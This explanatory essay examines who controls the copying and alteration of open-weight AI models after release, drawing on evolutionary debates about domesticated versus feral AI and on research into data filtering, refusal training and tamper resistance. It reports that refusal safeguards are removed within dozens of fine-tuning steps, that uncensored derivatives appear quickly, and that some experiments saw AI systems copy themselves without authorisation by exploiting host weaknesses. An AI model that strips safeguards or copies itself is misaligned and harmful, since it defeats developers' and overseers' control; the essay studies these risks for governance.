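# Who controls the copying of open-weight AI models after release

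## What publishing a model's weights hands over

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and determine the model's output for a given input. Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own machines and sell access to them. Others publish the weights, including Mistral in France, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and OpenAI for a few models. Even very large models are now published. In late October 2026, Mistral put a model with a trillion weights on Hugging Face, the largest hub (a website that hosts and distributes models), as reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

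To use the file, someone needs a program that loads the weights and a computer with enough memory to hold them. The program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies these through many layers of weights and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't change the weights or require a connection to the company that trained them.

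Memory is the main limit on who can run a downloaded model. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Their model card, OpenAI's *gpt oss 20b*, lists 16 gigabytes of memory as enough for the smaller one and a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor as enough for the larger. The smaller has 21 billion weights (Jackson 2025, *You Can Run OpenAI's New AI Model on a Laptop or Phone*). A trillion weights stored as compactly would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, more than any ordinary laptop has, so many more people can download a model that large than can run it. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest models to come mostly from well-resourced actors.

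Calling a model "open-weight" also commits its developer to less than calling it "open source". A developer can publish the weights and keep back the training data and code, and most do. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information on training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still copy and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model.

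### Keeping, running, altering and passing on

When a company serves a model from its own computers, customers send text in and get text back. The company alone decides whether the model continues to exist, who may run it, whether anyone alters it and whether anyone else receives it. Publishing the weights lets every holder, meaning any person or organisation with a working copy, make those four decisions.

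Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them, and the other things a holder can do with the weights depend on this. The file stays on the holder's disk, and the developer cannot delete or correct it remotely. A company can, however, replace a served model for all its users at once. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which the company cannot replace in this way. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A developer can publish a repaired version, but each holder chooses whether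 to switch to it.

People who use a model through a company's service must accept the company's conditions. It can check who they are, log what they ask, filter requests and answers, and close their accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without any of these controls. The filters are separate programs, so they can be left out. The Russian news site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) that Mistral warned that the safeguards on its own service do not carry over to people who host the trillion-weight model themselves, and that they have to build their own. The weights do retain the effects of training, including refusal training, the late stage that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

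Some companies also let customers alter a closed model through the company's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. But the altered model stays on the company's machines, and the company can switch it off, whereas someone who alters an open-weight model keeps the altered version.

Anyone who has a model's weights can give the whole model to a friend or upload it to a hub under a new name, while a customer of a served model can share only its outputs. The licence may forbid sharing the weights but doesn't physically prevent it. Developers can also ask for gated access, a hub feature that makes people meet conditions before they download. The gate applies only to the developer's own page, so it doesn't restrict copies that someone has downloaded and posted elsewhere.

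Different people can make these decisions. A hub stores and distributes models that it may never run, and most people who run a model on their own machine never alter it. A company controls all four decisions only as long as the weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but a thief would gain the same control as a holder of an open-weight model, possibly over a more capable model.

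### The kinds of derivative

The base model is the model as its developer released it, and a derivative is any model made from another. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four kinds of derivatives, and OpenCSG's *Model Tree*, the documentation of a different hub, lists the same four.

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on new examples, which shifts the existing weights a little at a time towards the behaviour in those examples. The outcome is a complete new set of weights.
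- An **adapter** leaves the base model's weights as they are and trains a small additional set of numbers, which the program applies on top. The file is small, but it works only with the model it was made for.
- A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by some form of averaging. Confusingly, people also speak of a "merged" model when they have only folded an adapter into its base, as the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) do.
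- **Quantization** stores the weights at lower precision, for example with four bits for each number where the original had sixteen. The model then fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality.

Quantization often goes together with repackaging, or republishing an existing model in another format or place without intentionally changing its behaviour. Someone who repackages a model decides little about what it does but has considerable influence over who can use it.

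### One model from release to a laptop

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model called Heron, with 20 billion weights. Alder chooses the training data, does the refusal training, picks a licence that allows reuse and decides against gated access. Alder can still cancel the release until an employee switches Heron's page on a hub from private to public.

A translator in Dar es Salaam downloads Heron and trains an adapter on Swahili contracts. She chooses the texts and decides to publish the adapter, but the training can have effects she did not choose. Tse et al. and Özcan et al. both cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards, and Özcan et al. add that standard evaluations often miss the change. With her adapter, Heron may decline fewer harmful requests than Alder's Heron does, and she may never find out.

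A hobbyist in Brazil, who has had no contact with Alder or the translator, merges the adapter into Heron. He quantizes the result from sixteen bits to four, which shrinks the file from about 40 gigabytes to about 10, and uploads it in a format for home computers. He chooses the precision and the name. He also decides whether the page mentions Heron, since hubs such as Hugging Face rely largely on uploaders to name the base model.

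A student finds the hobbyist's file, downloads it to a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and runs it offline. She chose the file, but the hub had some influence on what she saw. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, models with more visits and likes appear higher in the site's trending section.

Six months later Alder finds a fault and publishes Heron 1.1. It can put a notice on the old page that links to the new version, but the student's file does not change. For the repair to reach her, the translator would have to redo the adapter, the hobbyist would have to convert the model again, and she would have to download the result. Any of them might decline, or never hear about the fault.

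Real families of models can be much larger than Heron's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published on Hugging Face, and counts 146 over five generations, many of them from open-source developers outside IBM. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. IBM's release made the family possible, but its shape depended largely on which fine-tunes other people chose to build on.

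### Why people want the weights

Developers publish weights for different reasons. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 and found one small model that seemed designed only for a good balance of cost and performance, one from a company that says it is working towards artificial general intelligence, and one from a company whose stated mission is to open the most advanced models to everyone.

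Research is the clearest benefit to people who hold the weights. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, needs direct access to the weights, which a company's service does not provide. Outside researchers with the weights can also test a developer's claims about its own model. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

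Publishing a model's weights gives others a finished model without the cost of training it, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small company can adapt the model to legal drafting or medical notes, and a university can adapt it to a language that no large developer finds profitable.

Privacy is the main attraction for a hospital or law firm, which can run the model on its own computers without sending records to a third party. Running the model locally also works where there is no reliable internet. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model running on the phone, without a signal.

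Publishing weights also gives users independence from suppliers. Customers of a closed service can lose access when the company changes its prices or withdraws a model, or when a government intervenes. iXBT reported that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that demand rose for European models outside the reach of American export controls. The risk to customers is real, though Mistral has an obvious commercial interest in that demand.

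The total value of all this is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, and argue by analogy from open-source software. Two of the more enthusiastic accounts also come from interested parties: Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of release may outweigh the additional risk. In the report, that judgement applies to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and it depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues' framework concerns models at or near the frontier, which are the least likely to meet that condition.

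### A copy and the spread

Both the benefits of open weights and the loss of central control arise because the developer cannot see what holders do with the model. A clinic can therefore keep its patients' records in the building, but a holder can also train out the model's refusals without the developer seeing. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes open-weight models as open to use and modification without the initial developer's oversight or control. This description does not establish whether anyone else has taken over that control.

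Alder, the translator, the hobbyist and the student each chose to make their copy of Heron, and each could have refused. Every copy in Heron's history was made this way, by a person who had control over that particular copy. Control over the spread is the power of a person or body to change or stop the overall pattern of which versions become common, and nobody in that history clearly had it. Alder could publish a better version but could not make anyone use it, and the hobbyist may not have known that his file was putting a version with weakened refusals on other people's laptops. The hub came closest, since it could take down his page, but that would not have removed the student's copy.

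One view is that humans still control which versions of open-weight models spread, but that this control has passed from one company to many people who do not coordinate. The other is that there is no effective check, because there are so many selectors (people or bodies whose choices to use, copy or drop a model affect how common it becomes) and most are accountable to nobody. Both views are consistent with Heron's history. They differ on whether thousands of separate decisions like the translator's and the student's add up to control over the spread, or only to control over a very large number of copies. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI have a related dispute over whether such models are domesticated or feral.

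## Deciding what would count as control

The argument over whether AI models are domesticated or feral began with natural selection. Biologists have long needed to say when a population evolves, and what changes when people do the selecting. The first writers to apply these ideas to AI were mostly thinking of future systems that might outcompete humans, not models that a student can keep on a laptop. But they disagree about who decides which versions get copied, and that question arises as soon as a model's weights are released.

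### Three conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at a higher rate than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. When all three hold, the kinds that reproduce faster become more common. Specialists still argue about genetic drift, the rise or fall of a trait by chance, but according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) the three conditions are generally accepted as a reasonable summary.

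Heron's family meets the conditions. Alder's release, the translator's version and the hobbyist's four-bit file differ in what they do and in the hardware they need. The hobbyist's file inherits nearly all its behaviour from Heron and the adapter. People download some versions far more often than others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one copy in ten has weakened refusals, and that every month each ordinary copy becomes two copies and each weakened copy becomes three. The weakened version would make up 14% of copies after one month, 20% after two, and more than half after six. These shares would be the same whether people prefer the weakened version, fail to notice the difference, or download it because it comes first in a list.

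In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI development as a whole meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, companies and private users will adapt models to their different needs. He thinks each generation will resemble the one before, since developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked. He also expects some systems to spread faster than others, and he defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. He notes that a product can win users by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

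So far there is little to dispute. The alarming part is his further premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others and whether or not it is intended. He imagines companies instructing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent told never to break the law will generally lose to one told not to get caught, because the second has more options. Companies copy what works, and people hand over more decisions to keep up.

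On this account, careful developers cannot settle the matter, because even if some of them build AIs that put human interests first, others will build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete them. Open weights make this easier to picture, because those other developers can start from a careful developer's model instead of building their own.

### Who controls reproduction

In their 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify why one variant leaves more copies than another. They are met whether frost kills the weaker seedlings or a gardener pulls them up.

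Most of the evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes from populations in which nobody was choosing which ones reproduced, but Hendrycks applies it to AIs, where people do choose. In an appendix, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction makes no difference to whether evolution happens, but think it matters enormously for what evolution produces. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly because breeders killed the ones that attacked people or prevented them from breeding.

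They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as the fidelity of copying and the amount of exchange between lineages. The most important dimension for them is how far intelligent agents, rather than blind circumstance, direct the process.

Boudry and Friederich use the criterion that biologists most often use for domestication, which is control of reproduction. A population is domesticated while humans decide which individuals breed, and it goes feral when it escapes and breeds on its own again. Domestication can be partial. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard their domestication as incomplete at best. AI systems are still domesticated by this criterion, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making copies of itself that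 competed in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, they would go feral, and Boudry and Friederich would share much of Hendrycks's fear.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction completely, so the systems are domesticated in the same sense as the American Bully XL, a dog bred for aggression that can endanger its own owner. In domesticated evolution, they write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". An official who learns that open-weight models are domesticated therefore learns that humans are behind the copying, but not what those humans want.

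Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful than Hendrycks about competition. Air travel and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed over them. Pan Am's security failures, which the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed, led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But they think competition has this effect only if the pressure comes from things like customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability law. These work well on a company with a name, a reputation and assets, whereas the hobbyist who uploaded the four-bit Heron may have only a username.

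### Husbandry or ecology

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, appeared in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these scenarios match domestication and ferality.

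One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody selects which programs survive. Parasites evolve among them, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra runs in isolation from other computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see techniques like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming problems used as tests. In his view, people therefore still determine which agents have descendants, even when no human looks at the individual variants.

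In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three authors object that the domestication argument "largely presumes centralized control over replication and variation". They write that open-weight release "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can download the weights, copying and modifying them is easy, and many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, shape what succeeds.

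Their other objection is that selection happens at several stages of a model's life. A company may select for docility, but later platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, adversaries select for offensive ability, and markets can reward a quick release over a safe one. Each later stage can bring back traits that the developer removed. With Heron, Alder selected for refusals, the translator for good Swahili, and the hobbyist for a small file. The student probably took whatever was popular and fitted on her laptop. None of them set out to weaken the refusals, and after Alder nobody had much reason to check them.

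In the abstract, the three authors propose to gate replication and to treat model variants as genetic material. The press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, goes further and calls for centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this standard would rule out every open release, including harmless ones.

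Both camps have noticed that AI lineages mix, but they draw different conclusions. Boudry and Friederich expect especially free exchange where companies follow an open-source model. They think mixing weakens natural selection, which works best on separate branches that accumulate small changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an article on the PNAS paper, likens a model that finds and builds in useful code to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. The nearest equivalent among open-weight models is a merge. Whichever view is better, mixing makes a trait harder to stop, because once a merge has carried it into another lineage, taking down the version where it first appeared no longer removes it.

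### Whether many breeders add up to control

Boudry's essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, also in May 2026, accepts the description of open weights but rejects the label of blind selection. He argues that many human selectors with different and idiosyncratic preferences are still human selectors, so this is breeding without a centre. Domestication has usually worked this way too. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme, often without intending to. He adds that variety among the selectors makes AIs less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish and dominance-hungry one, just as breeders have taken dogs in many directions.

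Malicious users do not change his verdict. Someone who selects a model for attacks is a breeder with bad aims, and the harm comes from those aims. He compares such a person to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible in order to make money.

Boudry also made his case in a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits the chance of finding rare catastrophic failures. They add that deception would give AI systems leverage over people. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. Given the stakes,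 they write, regulators should not wait for certainty. The reply does not address the many-breeders argument, the part of Boudry's case that bears most directly on open weights.

That argument is sound as a classification. People made every copy of Heron, so if ferality means reproduction without people, Heron is not feral. But in the breeder scenario, humans both control reproduction and impose a criterion of success, and open weights separate the two. Each holder applies a criterion to their own copy, but nobody chose the combined criterion that determines each version's share of all copies. Boudry and Friederich concede something similar about markets, where competition can lead to outcomes that no participant intended.

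Their paper also required more than human choice over which systems get copied. To keep AI systems domesticated, they wrote, humans must always stay in control of the systems' reproduction, and decisions to copy some systems and discard others must follow "some overarching principles of planning for the further development of AI". Uncoordinated holders of model weights have no such principles. Medieval farmers had no overarching plan for wheat either. The later essay therefore still requires that humans choose but no longer requires a plan, although Boudry doesn't present this as a change.

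He could answer that the remark about planning was advice on keeping AI safe, not part of the definition. The two texts would then be consistent, but "domesticated" would mean only that some person decided on each copy, and the warning that domesticated systems may be dangerous would apply fully to open-weight models. If the definition includes planning, "domesticated" describes control over how a system spreads, and open-weight models don't qualify.

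Farmers, unlike holders, could also look at and taste what they had grown. Potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as Boudry and Friederich recount, but people who ate them could find out quickly. The translator might read a thousand fluent contracts from her version of Heron without learning that it has stopped declining dangerous requests, because she never makes such requests. Müller and colleagues raise the limits of testing by outward behaviour against breeders in general, but these limits matter more for a hobbyist who tries ten prompts than for a company with an evaluation team.

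A neglected crop also disappears, because old seed stops sprouting, whereas an abandoned model file stays unchanged. Boudry's evidence that domestication works comes largely from companies, which he says respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. That works for a model the company serves itself, but Heron 1.1 did not replace the old Heron.

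His claim about convergence depends on which preferences the selectors share. Dogs vary in size, coat and temperament because people wanted different things from them, but most tolerate their owners because hardly anyone wanted a dog that didn't. Many breeders together produce variety in the traits they disagree about and uniformity in those they agree about. Holders who want different languages and writing styles could therefore still converge on models that refuse less, if enough of them find refusals annoying. The obvious test is uncensored models, which are derivatives whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed or weakened. Convergence would also be easier if most copies came from a few distributors. None of this would show that AIs are becoming selfish or hungry for dominance, the outcome Boudry was discussing.

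The word "ecology" is also problematic. Tierra's programs copy themselves, while an open-weight file stays on a disk until a person or another program does something with it. Müller and colleagues cite self-copying experiments, but these concern a different route, in which the AI system starts the copying. Open weights shorten that route because the file is already on the holder's machine, where an agent with permission to run commands could reach it. But Müller and colleagues say that this self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. It shows an ability that could lead to an ecosystem, and the experiments do not show whether any such population exists outside a laboratory.

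On another point, Boudry has the weaker argument. Müller and his co-authors argue that breeders chose animals and plants for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect how controllable they are, whereas people select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans keep control. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But in his paper with Friederich, he describes a chess program's goal as myopic and circumscribed, and notes that the program has no conception of what it is. The example is therefore weak evidence about general models that write code and act on a computer.

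### What one holder in ten thousand can do

People who see no effective check on open weights often rely on something simpler than evolution: with enough holders, somebody will do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In their model, N people can each undertake some initiative on their own, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows its true value. Each person makes an estimate with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

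1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of estimating a positive value. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about one half. All four mean well and their estimates are correct on average, but the most optimistic estimate decides what happens.

The formula applies to any independent decision, whatever the motive, so it also applies to holders. Suppose each holder of Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making and publishing a particular unwanted derivative, such as one that gives detailed help with fraud. The chance that the derivative appears is then about 9.5% with 1,000 holders, 63% with 10,000, and 99.3% with 50,000.

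The 1 in 10,000 figure is an illustration and could be far too high or too low. Some holders don't care about the common good, which raises p. Holders also read the same forums and use the same tools, so their decisions are likely to cluster. For a given p, clustering lowers the chance that anyone acts, but it means that several may act when one does. Even so, for an easy modification and a popular model, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that someone will act.

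The formula shows that the unwanted derivative will exist, but not that it will spread. The difference is easy to miss, partly because Bostrom and colleagues use an example in which the spread needed no further human help. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, where there were hardly any in the wild, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. With 50,000 holders, the expected number who publish the unwanted Heron is five, and their uploads stay where they are unless other people download them or pass them on. The most determined holder decides whether a version exists, but that version's share of all copies depends on what large numbers of people want and can easily find. The curse therefore doesn't refute the many-breeders argument.

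Some harms, though, require only that a derivative exist. One that gives useful help to someone building a weapon can do harm without becoming common, so the preferences of the other 49,995 holders hardly matter.

The same formula makes beneficial derivatives nearly certain, including ones that almost every holder would have thought not worth making. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, they also concede that the historical record does not support the principle. Holders of open weights would also find it hard to follow, because they rarely know how many other holders there are, let alone what the others think.

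### Four tests

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a practical complaint about the distinction between breeders and ecosystems: it will be hard to govern with until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They suggest checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist from one instance to the next, what makes it vary, what selects among the variants, and what it can reach, such as browsers or cloud computers. The list suits agents that act and modify themselves. Most open-weight files do nothing until someone uses them, so for these the more useful questions are about people. The dispute supplies four:

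1. Does a human choose each copy?
2. Can that human see the traits that matter?
3. Can anyone stop a version?
4. Does anyone answer for it?

The choosing and seeing tests concern control over a copy, while the stopping and answering tests mainly concern control over how copies spread. A model can pass one test and fail another, and most answers will be matters of degree. The tests measure control rather than safety, since an army's targeting system could pass all four.

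Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is whether a human chooses each copy. Downloading a file meets this criterion. Setting up a program to fetch the latest version every night and then forgetting about it also meets it, but more weakly. A model copying itself to another machine unasked does not meet it.

Seeing the traits that matter means being able to find out, before using a copy or passing it on, whether it will behave in ways that could cause harm. The student would need to know whether her copy of Heron still declines dangerous requests, and a hospital might need to know whether quantization has made the model less accurate about drug doses. A published test helps only if the people who choose the copies know about it and can run it.

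A sensible test of whether a person or body can stop a version is whether it can keep the version from becoming common, or make it rare after it has. Requiring the removal of every copy would be too strict. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss goals that need everyone's cooperation and that any one person can spoil, and a full recall is such a goal. If Alder asked 50,000 holders to delete Heron, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping it, the chance that every copy would disappear would be 0.7%. Rana and Singh propose that developers sign AI agents and be able to revoke them. With open weights, that would work only as long as the program that runs the model checks the signature, and the holder chooses the program.

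Someone answers for a copy if they can be identified and bear some consequence when it does harm, as Pan Am did. This takes a record of who changed what. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep such records, including records of adapters and merges, but nobody in Heron's history had to. Suppose a flatmate uses the student's laptop and gets instructions that Alder had trained Heron to withhold. An adapter for Swahili contracts caused this, but the page where the student downloaded the file need not mention the translator.

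## Checking what the developer settled before release

Releasing Heron is the last decision that Alder makes alone. After that, Alder influences the student's copy only through whatever it built into the file that the translator and the hobbyist haven't changed, deliberately or by accident. To judge how much control a developer keeps, one has to ask how hard it would be for a holder to undo each of the developer's choices.

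### Whether and when to release

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from uncensored versions that other people may make. They would publish a green model in full. For a yellow one, they recommend a restricted or staged release, such as giving access to vetted researchers or having the developer run the model as a service while it decides whether to release the weights. A red one stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. They set a stricter limit than for closed models because a developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. A capability that would be tolerable behind a company's service may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

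Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. The company then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, in a framework it helped to write. Staging lets a developer find faults while it can still fix them for everyone, and gives defenders some time to prepare, but it no longer restrains anyone once the weights are public.

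Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises between open and closed release. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers, but then the two parts must communicate for every fragment of text, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Heron has hundreds of times as many.

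Developers mostly make this decision without outside review. The US government began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026. Little is public about it, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

### How large to make the model

A holder can compress Heron but cannot cheaply turn it into a model with a trillion weights. Size limits who can run a model and affects how dangerous it becomes without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues call the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards the "safety gap", and they cite evidence that it widens as models grow. By choosing Heron's size, Alder therefore partly determines how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, before refusal training begins.

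Filtering the training data may also work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which leaving out a subject reduced performance on that subject more in larger models. The largest model in that study had 1.8 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Heron. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

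### What the model never learned

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold things it may know, while data filtering tries to keep the model from learning them by removing documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second key update to the International AI Safety Report (November 2025) that filtering can "more robustly prevent misuse" of open-weight models than methods applied after training, though they considered the whole field immature.

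*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). For the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

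The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they scored at about chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps, or small updates to the weights. Safeguards added to a finished model failed in less than a tenth as many steps.

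Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. The translator never meant to change what Heron would do for a bioterrorist. If Alder had filtered Heron's training data, fine-tuning it on her contracts would probably not have restored the missing biology.

O'Brien and colleagues are careful about how much this proves. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. But a state or a well-funded group could pay that much.

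Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. One of the safeguards added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. They add that someone who can find the right passage by searching may not gain much from the model anyway.

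Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. Other teams filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular document. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning virology but would do little to prevent fraud, which mostly takes fluent writing. Hacking is also hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

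Stephen Casper co-led the project with Kyle O'Brien and also belonged to the writing group for the key update, so the update's favourable judgement is not independent confirmation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL, provide some independent confirmation in *DETER*. They likewise found that filtering training data lasts longer than removing knowledge after training. They also trained a model on filtered data while repeatedly pushing it away from the unwanted subject, using medicine as a stand-in. With a one-billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. The test measured how well the model predicted medical text, not how much it could help someone carry out a task.

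The evidence is thinner for models that people use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published and found no precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025.

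The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. Researchers later found that fine-tuning on those genomes improves some of the model's risky capabilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear how much protection the filtering still gives.

### What refusal training leaves in place

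Removing refusal training makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise decline, while leaving most of its other abilities intact. Casper and colleagues found that attackers have consistently undone even the best safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps. Researchers set up their attacks differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, but the difference is large.

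Refusals can also be removed quickly. Russinovich (2026) writes in *Fool's Gold* that altered versions appear within days of essentially every popular model's release. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that the last two can remove a model's refusals and republish it for ordinary users. A developer therefore can't judge the risk by whether a typical user could remove the refusals, because that user can download a version without them.

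Refusal training still has some value in an open release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A student who downloaded Alder's own file would get a model with Alder's refusal training intact. That default lasts unless a holder removes it, deliberately or by accident.

### Safeguards meant to resist alteration

Several research groups have tried to make a model's refusals, or its lack of certain knowledge, hard to train away, a property called tamper resistance. Those who propose these methods often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for only several hundred training steps. Attempts to make a finished model forget a subject do worse, and Bengio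 and colleagues cite studies that reversed them with fewer than 100 examples.

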